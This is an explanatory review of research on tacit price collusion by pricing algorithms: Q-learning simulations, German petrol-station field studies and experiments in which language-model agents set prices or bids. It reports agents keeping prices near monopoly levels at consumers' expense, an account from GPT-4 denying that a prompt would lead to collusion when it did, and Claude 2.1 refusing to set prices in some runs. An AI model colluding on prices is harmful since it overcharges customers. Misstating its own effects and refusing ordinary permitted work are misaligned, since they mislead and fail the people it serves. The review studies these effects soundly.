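| Replace the rival with a grim-trigger strategy that starts at a high price | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods and set off permanent punishment |
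| Pair up programs from different training runs | Price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Calculate the best possible reply to the partner's frozen strategy | Programs could earn 17.5% more on average |

The first row confirms the 2020 finding. The second is harder to reconcile with it, because a firm that raises its price helps its rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain both results by the structure of the tables. Once learning stops, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation. In 89% of pairs, every situation eventually leads to the same resting point or cycle, so prices return there whatever disturbed them. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure, 92%, but took it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation. In the run they mapped in detail, prices passed through low levels on the way back from almost any starting point, which could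 also explain the dip after a small cut.

The price-increase test is inconclusive because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, theory allows strategies that respond to any departure from the expected price, including an increase. The profit calculation is stronger evidence against deterrence, which requires cheating to be unprofitable. Here a program would have profited from cheating if it had followed a whole plan of price changes instead of undercutting once and returning to its usual strategy.

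This appears to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both programs were playing best replies in about half of their runs and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier check considered only one changed price at a time, starting from the prices the programs actually reached. If so, both numbers can be right. Most of the new pairs also stopped training after a fixed two million periods instead of following the original stopping rule. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under that rule, the possible gain shrank to 10.4%, which is still large, though five pairs is a small sample. On present evidence, Q-learning programs deter a single, poorly planned price cut but would be vulnerable to a well-planned one.

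Customers pay too much whether or not the high prices depend on two programs having trained together. If they do, replacing or retraining one of the programs should lower prices, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues saw this when they paired programs that had trained with different partners and let them keep learning. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

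### Too slow for a real shop

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a run took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, or eight years for one that changes it every five minutes.

Den Boer and colleagues explain part of the delay. While both programs mostly pick prices at random, punishing a rival achieves nothing, because the rival's next price hardly depends on earlier prices. In their two-price market, no punishing strategy was a best reply until the share of random picks had fallen to about one half. Even then, both programs had to pick the high price at the same time by chance, often enough for both to learn that it was profitable.

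Their more basic objection is that the firm's discounted profit depends almost entirely on which prices are on the list. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of the total value the firm is supposed to maximise. During the first 165 periods, the program follows its own table less than once on average and otherwise picks at random. Random picks from the original list earn 0.280 per period, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random picks would earn 0.172. A more patient firm would care about later profits, but in the two-price market the share of collusive outcomes fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

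Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged the problem of speed, but pointed out that profits start to rise long before a run settles and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. The re-matching result limits how far such training can help, since the programs would need tens of thousands of further periods at real prices to adapt to an unfamiliar rival. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and his co-authors also stress that the two firms have to use the same algorithm, settings and price list, and start on the same date. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange all this.

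The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. The objection that Q-learning learns too slowly largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are trained before they set any prices. Fish and colleagues' runs lasted only 300 periods.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence is from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether the software had raised margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. They did not know which stations had bought the software, or when, because firms rarely reveal this, as they had explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022).

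They therefore inferred adoption from prices. For each station, they looked for a structural break, a date on which its pricing behaviour changed abruptly in ways that suggest software, such as much more frequent repricing. Most breaks fell around when the software became widely available, which supports the method, though some stations may have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station whose local market was already becoming more profitable might also be more willing to pay for software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's national decision is less likely to reflect conditions in one station's local market.

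In an earlier working paper, Assad reported that margins rose by 9% after adoption, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one of them adopted, and rose by 28% when both did. (A 28% increase would turn a margin of 8 cents per litre into about 10 cents.) Harrington (2024) quotes a 2023 version of the paper in which margins in three-station markets rose only if all three stations adopted.

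The software did not raise margins at stations without a competitor. It should have if it only helped a station understand its own customers, so the increase at stations with competitors seems to come from how rival stations' programs affect each other.

Price data cannot show what caused that effect. The two programs may have learned to retaliate, or they may have stopped testing low prices, as critics of the Q-learning experiments would suspect. Harrington notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, so rival stations may have used the same product, and its design could have softened competition without any learning. Managers may also have told the software to match the rival station's price. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* acknowledges that field studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices.

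Making a petrol station briefly undercut its rivals would help distinguish these explanations, but outside researchers cannot do this. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a short article based on the study, say that they based their understanding of the facts on public price data and considered competition only from an economic point of view. They did not examine the pricing programs.

### Amazon, and language models in live markets

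Online marketplaces have several features that should make tacit collusion easier. Calvano and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Amazon also lets a seller's software look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query, so a seller can detect a rival's price cut almost at once. Musolff has studied pricing algorithms on Amazon, in work whose title mentions price wars and tacit collusion. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* cautions that the prices in this research, like those in the petrol study, do not show what mechanism produced them.

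There is much less evidence about language models. The CMA said in March 2026 that they have given businesses cheap access to technology that can inform or automate pricing. But it thought the current reality of agentic AI (systems that plan and act on a goal given in everyday language) "may be modest". For example, the merchant agents mentioned earlier can leave final approval to a person.

The CMA lists field studies only on petrol and Amazon. Its examples of language models reaching high prices all come from simulations, and it cites no case of tacit collusion among them in a real market. That is weak evidence that none exists, because anyone looking for such a case would first have to work out from prices which sellers were using a language model, just as the petrol researchers had to work out which stations were using pricing algorithms.

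## Experiments with identical language models that cannot communicate

In a simulation, researchers can give both sellers the same software, run the same market dozens of times, and restart a run with one sentence changed, which they can't do with real petrol stations. Fish and colleagues ran such simulations with language models. They collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024 from a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old, so most of their numbers are of historical interest. The March 2026 version of their paper adds a test of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

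An even earlier GPT-4 experiment, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (Han, Wu and Xiao, 2023), found the same general pattern in a simpler market. Firm 1 sells $q_1 = 1400 - 200p_1 + 100p_2$ units at a cost of 2 each, and firm 2 has the same cost and symmetric demand. The competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Two agents that started at a price of 2 explored the range in between and settled at around 7. But Han and colleagues list only one or two runs for each setting. They also told the agents that this was "not a zero-sum game" and that the goal was not to beat the other player, which comes close to recommending cooperation. Fish and colleagues gave no such hint and ran enough markets to compare prompt wordings.

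### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues added one of two endings to the instruction to maximise long-run profit, and both firms in a market received the same ending. Both endings encourage the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The profit prompt also warns against actions that "undermine profitability". The sales prompt allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each prompt and measured prices and profits over the last 50 periods.

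Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the profit prompt, prices were higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some markets, and joint profits were close to the monopoly maximum. The difference in prices between the prompts is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), as expected, because profits change little with price near the monopoly level.

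The extra sentence in the sales prompt stated a fact about demand that the agents already knew. Fish and colleagues asked new agents, before they had seen any market data, whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence apparently led agents to charge less by changing how they used that fact.

A shopkeeper reading the two prompts would have little reason to suspect that one leads to much higher prices, and asking the model would not help. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

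### Planting a plan in the notes

The agents' notes suggest one reason for the difference. Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 markets into 88,419 sentences and used software to sort them into 20 groups by meaning. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices in a range that had worked and about reacting to the competitor. Agents with the sales prompt wrote more about exploring and undercutting. But the prompt might affect the notes and the prices separately, in which case the notes would not explain the difference.

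Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to the start of an early period, from 2 to 13. They replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had the model choose a price again. One such sentence, taken from another agent's notes, warned that drastic price drops could start a price war and erode profits. They tried three sentences on each of the two agents in 42 markets and 12 periods, which gave them 3,024 new prices to compare with the original ones.

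The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. Fish and colleagues describe this as about 5% of the monopoly markup, though 0.039 out of 0.92 is closer to 4%. The increase is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. It was 0.058 with the sales prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues think that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, so the planted sentence added less.

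They then used the same method to plant four sentences about undercutting. Prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 observations, and this time the effect was larger with the profit prompt (0.050) than with the sales prompt (0.025).

In both experiments, the researchers also deleted the agent's own plan and insights, and that deletion alone could have moved the price. But they deleted the same things each time, so the deletion cannot explain why prices rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The difference between the two results, 0.077, is therefore a better measure of how much a plan's content matters than either result alone. It is about a sixth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

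Still, the experiment measured only the next price, near the start of a run, and worries about price wars might have no effect 200 periods later. The agents also rarely wrote about price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mention one, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The worry could influence prices without appearing in the notes, as Fish and colleagues suspect, but then the notes would not be evidence of it.

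### How strongly the agents responded to each other

Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the prices themselves. Using periods 101 to 300, they estimated how an agent's price depends on its own last price and on its rival's:

$$p_{i,t} = k_i + \gamma\,p_{i,t-1} + \lambda\,p_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

$\gamma$ measures how sticky an agent's own price is, and $\lambda$ measures how much the agent responds to its rival's last price. The constant $k_i$ differs for each firm in each run, so the estimates reflect changes within a market. $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain.

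| | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price ($\gamma$) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price ($\lambda$) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

If a rival cuts its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit prompt cuts its own price by about 0.01 in the next period, and an agent with the sales prompt cuts it by about 0.002. Because prices are sticky, the response fades over several periods. Fish and colleagues find this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy that is stronger under the profit prompt, which also led to higher prices.

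The responses go in the right direction, but they are much too small to deter undercutting. Suppose that both firms charge the monopoly price and one of them cuts to 1.66 for a single period, which is its most profitable cut. By the demand formula it earns 0.412 instead of 0.337, a gain of about 0.074. With the profit-prompt estimates, its rival charges 0.027 less in the next period, and that reduction roughly halves in every later period. All of this costs the undercutting firm about 0.026, or a third of what it gained, even if it values future profit as much as present profit. With the sales-prompt estimates the cost is 0.004. (The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues reacted far more sharply to a forced undercut.)

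A lasting price cut would provoke only a slightly larger response. The rival's price would eventually fall by $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ times the cut, which is 20% of the cut with the profit prompt and 3% with the sales prompt. Even at 20%, a very patient firm would gain by undercutting any shared price above about 1.56, and the agents charged far more than that.

So either the agents would react much more strongly to a large, sudden cut, or something other than actual retaliation keeps their prices up. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the response is proportional to the cut and averages over the price changes that occurred. An agent that ignores a cut of 0.02 but would start a price war after a cut of 0.30 produces small coefficients as long as no agent makes the large cut. Forcing an agent to undercut would answer the question, but Fish and colleagues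 did not try this. The agents may also predict retaliation that would never come, which would be enough to keep prices up as long as neither agent tests the prediction by undercutting.

### Noise, unequal products and impatience

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment under several other conditions, always with two firms. They did not test larger markets.

In one variant, demand fluctuated at random through small changes in the value of buying nothing. Prices stayed above the competitive level in 21 markets with each prompt, and were again higher with the profit prompt. This is a mild test because, at the monopoly price, the fluctuations change a firm's sales by about 5%, while a rival's best undercut reduces them by 40%. The agents could also see each other's prices, so they never faced Stigler's problem of detecting a secret price cut.

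In 12 markets with each prompt, one firm had a better product (quality 2.75 instead of 2). Both firms still kept their prices above the competitive level, and the firm with the better product charged and earned more.

When one firm had the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival. It also charged less than agents did when both had the profit prompt. The profit prompt is therefore lucrative partly because the rival uses it too.

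Fish and colleagues also added to the sales prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. If this made the agents less patient, prices should have fallen, but the average price over 12 markets was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. The wording was too weak to test the effect of patience, because even a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers its profit sooner, and two firms need a discount factor of only 0.39 to sustain the monopoly price by grim trigger. Oddly, the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to consider it more.

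### GPT-5.2, two years later

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt and a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering. The table shows the results on the scales used earlier. It leaves out GPT-4 with the profit prompt because Fish and colleagues show those results only in a graph.

| Market | Average price | Profit per firm | Price index | Collusion index |
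|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 0.286 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 0.283 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 did not compete prices down either, so the GPT-4 result was not limited to an early model. But GPT-5.2 captured much less of the possible profit than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. Its profits were also low for its prices, since each firm would have earned 0.325 if both had charged the average price of 1.79 in every period. The median price was lower than the average, at 1.72, and the median profit was higher than the average, at 0.292, which is 60% of the way to monopoly. Some markets with very high prices and poor profits probably raised the average price and lowered the average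 profit.

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only with the profit prompt, so it remains unclear whether the prompt's wording affects newer models as much as it affected GPT-4. They add that in their follow-up work, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also tended towards high prices, to varying degrees.

### Low bids in auctions

Buyers can collude too, by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Both bidders value the item at $v$. If they compete, each bids $v$ and earns nothing. If both bid zero and each wins half the auctions, each earns $0.5v$ per auction on average.

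The researchers again compared two prompts, with 12 runs each. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned $0.115v$ on average, or 23% of that maximum. Agents reminded that higher bids win more auctions competed almost fully and earned $0.006v$, about 1%. Whether the agents coordinated in the auctions therefore depended on one sentence in the prompt, while in the pricing experiments both prompts led to high prices.

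### Dividing up the products

Rivals can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had agents for two firms choose how much to produce of two products, A and B. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity. Firm 1's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and firm 2's were the reverse. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and each saw the last 15 rounds.

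If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800.

In a run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the firms divided the products completely. For both products, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared market shares, reached 1.0, the value for a market with one seller. Under competition it would have been about 0.54. Consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Two perfect monopolists would have reduced it to 67%.

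By the same formulas, a firm could have earned an extra 200 in the next round by making 20 units of the product it had given up. Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. The agents' notes partly support this. One GPT-4.1 agent planned to watch for its competitor's return or sudden retaliation, but a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent argued for returning to a market it had abandoned.

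The prompt is another possible explanation. Lin and colleagues told the agents that producing very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if this was more profitable, especially when costs were high. An agent that abandons its more expensive product may simply be following this advice. Costs alone do not explain this, because GPT-4.1 agents also reached a collusive outcome in a run with costs of 49 and 50, where competing firms would share both markets almost equally. But the prompt still included the advice, and measuring its influence would require running the same market without it.

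Lin and colleagues also tested five other models, each paired with itself. Many of these pairs divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm consumers. A high concentration index is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because a firm alone in a market may still produce a lot.

### The same market in English and Portuguese

If a few words in a prompt can change prices, translating the whole prompt might too. Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, tested this in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), reusing the market of Han and colleagues. They ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, in Portuguese. They also compared a neutral prompt with an "active" one that encourages the agent to explore prices for more profit.

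In this market, each firm earns 3,200 per round at the competitive price of 6 and 3,600 at the monopoly price of 8. The last column of the table shows the collusion index calculated from the profits that Neves and Bussmann report.

| Model and language | Prompt | Median prices of the two firms | Mean profit per firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | neutral | 6.80 and 6.20 | 3,178 | −0.06 |
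| Gemini, Portuguese | neutral | 7.10 and 7.00 | 3,495 | 0.74 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | neutral | 7.49 and 7.36 | 3,425 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, English | active | 7.30 and 7.30 | 3,371 | 0.43 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | active | 8.30 and 8.30 | 3,557 | 0.89 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | active | 7.01 and 8.90 | 3,311 | 0.28 |

Neves and Bussmann conclude that the agents colluded tacitly in every setting and that language influenced how much they colluded. The first row does not fit this conclusion well. Median prices were above 6, but prices swung so widely that the firms earned slightly less than they would have under competition.

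The effect of language is also uncertain. Neves and Bussmann report selected representative runs, without statistics over repeated runs. With the neutral prompt, Gemini's median prices were 0.30 and 0.80 higher in Portuguese than in English. But in the English run, two copies of the same model with the same instructions ended up 0.60 apart, so the difference between languages could be chance. About twenty runs in each language, the number Fish and colleagues used to compare their prompts, would probably show whether it is.

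### Are the agents just bad at pricing, or reciting a textbook?

As with Q-learning, high prices could result from a failure to find more profitable ones. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested each model as the only seller in the market, where the best price is the monopoly price and collusion is impossible. GPT-4 found that price in all three of its runs, and within 100 periods it was earning 99% of the maximum profit almost all the time. None of the four other models reached the right price in any run, and two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended early because the model refused to set prices. Because of these results, Fish and colleagues used only GPT-4 in their main experiment.

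GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 further runs in which it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period. Han and colleagues got a similar result when they made the two products in their own market completely independent, so that each firm was in effect a monopolist. Both agents charged the monopoly price of 8.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much profit the agents would be missing if their high prices were a mistake. At the monopoly price, a firm could raise its profit by 22% for one period by undercutting. At 1.69, the average price with the sales prompt, the best undercut would add only 5%. A seller that comes within 1% of the maximum when it is alone should notice a missed gain of 22%, and probably one of 5%, if its rival's price stays fixed. But the rival's price keeps changing, which makes each experiment harder to learn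 from, and the monopoly test does not measure how well an agent copes with that.

Some of the outcomes are clearly mistakes. With the profit prompt, GPT-4 sometimes set prices above the monopoly level, which leaves both firms worse off than the monopoly price would. In the last row of the table above, one Sabiá-3 agent had a median price of 8.90 and earned 2,208 per round while its rival charged about 7. It could have earned about 3,600 by charging 6.25. Poor optimisation therefore explains some of the high prices in these experiments, but it is unlikely to explain markets that end close to monopoly profit.

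The other objection is that the models were trained on many texts about oligopoly and reproduce their lessons whatever the market. Some of the notes do sound like generic business advice. One of the 20 groups of sentences that Fish and colleagues found is mainly about cutting production costs, which the agents could not do. Lin and colleagues chose a market with two products partly because few published texts discuss it, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a known answer.

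If GPT-4 were merely reciting, it should have set high prices everywhere. A single run by Han and colleagues is weak evidence that it did not. When they made the two products identical, the agents' prices settled just above the cost of 2, although both could have charged the monopoly price of 8.

If this pricing behaviour does come from training data, new models could learn it before they set any prices. Fish and colleagues point out that court cases and research papers about algorithmic collusion, including their own, may become part of that data and make later models more likely to price this way. Nobody can yet test this reliably, because researchers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular documents in its training data.

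## Experiments with firms that differ in model, patience or data

Rival shops will rarely run the same model with the same instructions and data, because they buy software from different vendors, their owners want different things, and one may pay for better market data. Two research projects have tested whether prices stay high despite such differences, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Keppo and colleagues call collusion among AI agents fragile, while Lee finds that mixing different models does not by itself reduce it.

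### Different goals and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues put two sellers in the standard market, both running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The prompt told each agent to maximise discounted profit and stated its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. Agents normally saw data from up to 100 past periods, including their rival's prices. To make the data unequal, the researchers hid the rival's prices from one agent, which then saw only its own prices, sales and profits.

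Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. The two prices could meet the 5% condition at any level, so short-sighted pairs that settled at the competitive price met it too.

| Pairing | Final price | Lift over the competitive price | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
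| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Full data and own data only | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Large model and small model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and frozen Q-learning | 1.51 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learning | 1.58 | 8% | 1,000 |

Pairs of one patient and one short-sighted agent ended with prices 10% above the competitive price of 1.47. Threats alone could not have kept prices that high, because a short-sighted agent would undercut any shared price above 1.47. In a run that Keppo and colleagues present as representative, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The short-sighted agent was doing almost exactly what its prompt asked, since by the demand formula its best reply to 1.65 was 1.55, which would have earned it less than 1% more. The patient agent gave up more, about 5%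 of its profit in each period. But it still earned 0.264, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price, because its rival was also charging more.

Economists call this price leadership. One firm holds a high price, and the others maximize their profit by pricing somewhat below it. If the rival always chooses the most profitable price for the current period, the leader does best by charging about 1.64, and the rival then charges about 1.55. These prices average 8% above the competitive price, close to what Keppo and colleagues observed, and they involve no threat. The leader earns 0.237, which is more than it would earn by competing but less than the follower's 0.295.

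In theory, the better-informed agent in the runs with unequal data should have an incentive to undercut, because its rival cannot see it do so. This happened in the representative run, where the agent without price data held its price at 1.60 and the informed agent settled at 1.55 after writing that its rival's steady price allowed it to undercut slightly.

Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked price data, so the drop in prices may have come from having less data rather than unequal data. Bichler and colleagues ran that comparison with identical agents in the same demand system. Hiding rivals' prices from both agents roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the raw price history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. Each result comes from only five runs, which varied widely, but the results suggest that prices can fall without unequal data.

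Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Prices ended 57% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% above it with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and 42% above it with two agents that had unequal data. Differences therefore lowered prices again, which helped customers, but they probably raised profits too. The two patient agents charged 2.31, which is so far above the monopoly price of 1.92 that each firm earns only 0.239. The patient and short-sighted agents charged 2.00, where each firm earns 0.333, close to the monopoly profit of 0.337.

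Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, although even a firm that cares only about the current period should charge 1.47. So the discount factor in the prompt seems to have affected the agents' pricing in some way besides making them less patient.

### A Q-learning rival and a smaller model

Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learning programs against each other, then matched a trained program with a language-model agent. The frozen version of the program stopped learning once it was matched with the agent, while the adaptive version kept learning. Neither pairing settled within 1,000 periods. For these two rows of the table, they report the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, so the average price was probably higher than the table shows.

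Keppo and colleagues conclude that the Q-learning program could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning programs also lose most of their high prices when they meet an unfamiliar program of their own kind. The problem may therefore have been that the opponent was unfamiliar, rather than that it was a language model. The Q-learning programs may also have been badly trained. At the rate that Keppo and colleagues give, random experimentation fades a thousand times faster than in the main setting of Calvano and colleagues. This leaves about 250 random choices over a whole run, far too few to explore a table with thousands of cells. Pairing the language model with a well-trained program, and pairing that program with an unfamiliar one of its own kind, would help separate these explanations.

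Replacing one 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly lowered the price, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because, in their representative run, it changed its price less often and wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times before period 345. But the smaller model charged more, on average 1.89 against 1.82 before period 345 and about 1.80 against 1.75 at the end, so it was the leader if the leader is the firm that holds the higher price. At the final prices, the larger model earned about 0.343 per period and the smaller one 0.300.

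The two models also belong to the same family. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, found that a 7-billion-parameter model from that family was enough to produce tacit collusion, and that bigger versions behaved similarly. The 14-billion model would therefore probably have kept prices high against a copy of itself. A test with a small model that doesn't collude with a copy of itself would be more informative.

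### Why three firms charged more than two

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents running the 32-billion model. They report lifts of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% with two, three, four and five firms, but measure each against 1.47, the competitive price for two firms. The competitive price falls as firms join, so the table gives lifts recalculated from the demand formula.

| Firms | Final price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported lift | Recalculated lift | Price index |
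|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Part of the price increase from two firms to three comes from a change in demand. With a third product on sale, fewer customers leave without buying at any given price, so the monopoly price rises by 0.08, but the agents' price rose by 0.20. Three firms reached the full monopoly price, while two had stopped about a quarter of the way short of it.

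A likely reason is that the monopoly price for three firms is a round number, 2.00. The ten runs ended at an average of 2.000 with a standard deviation of 0.018, and one agent justified 2.00 by saying that it matched its competitors' strategies. A focal price may have made coordination easier for three firms than for two, whose monopoly price of 1.92 does not stand out. A researcher could test this by multiplying every amount of money by a non-round factor, much as Fish and colleagues vary the currency unit. If the round number is responsible, three firms should then do no better than two.

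Patience explains neither the rise nor the later fall, because with a discount factor of 0.95 firms could sustain the monopoly price by grim trigger in all four markets. Coordinating is harder with more firms, though, and Keppo and colleagues' rule for when a market has settled also becomes stricter. It requires every pair of prices to stay within 5% of each other, which means one pair for two firms and ten pairs for five. The five-firm markets never met this rule, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion failed to emerge. Yet the five-firm price in the table, which is the lowest of the five firms' prices in the last period, was still 15% above the competitive level.

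Other experiments also found no limit at four or five firms. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce and invest, and prices stayed above the competitive level in three experiments, mainly because the leading firms cut output. Bichler and colleagues ran single markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Three identical agents kept cycling between high and low prices, while four agents reached the highest price allowed and stayed there. With so few runs, neither study provides much evidence about the effect of market size, but both show that language models can keep prices high in markets with four or five firms.

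### Four models in eleven combinations

Lee kept the goal and the data the same for every firm and changed only the model. The four models were Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. Each four-firm market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Each of the eleven combinations ran 20 times for 200 periods.

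These were each company's cheapest models, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level. The names in the table below refer to these four models at these settings, and the results are weak evidence about the companies' other models. With the "high" reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average kept prices between the competitive and monopoly levels in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, while gpt-5-nano never settled on a price.

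The "expected" columns give the average of the matching same-model markets. A market counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods include a noticeable price change.

| Market | Collusion index | Expected index | Average price | Expected price | Settled runs of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | – | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | – | 14 |
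| GPT only | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

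The same-model markets differ from one another far more than chance would explain, but the effects of mixing models are less certain. Over all runs, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). In Lee's main test, no single mixed market shows a significant effect after correction for seven comparisons. The drop in the market with all four models is barely significant in a second test (p = 0.049). The small overall increase for Gemini with GPT is not reliable evidence of an effect, because the change was negative in the first ten runs and positive in the second ten.

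### Opening prices and markets stuck too high

Much of the pattern comes from the prices firms set in the first period. All 220 Gemini firms opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude firms at 2.50. DeepSeek firms opened at 2.74 on average and GPT firms at 1.87, with much more variation. The monopoly price is 2.05, so prices usually fall at first in a market with a Gemini or Claude firm.

Prices moved quickly for about 30 periods. After that, Gemini firms changed their price in only 8% of periods and Claude firms in 3%, so the prices they had settled on lasted for the rest of the run. Lee argues that Gemini raises the collusion index in mixed markets because it starts and settles at the highest prices. Claude starts lower and follows its rivals down before it settles.

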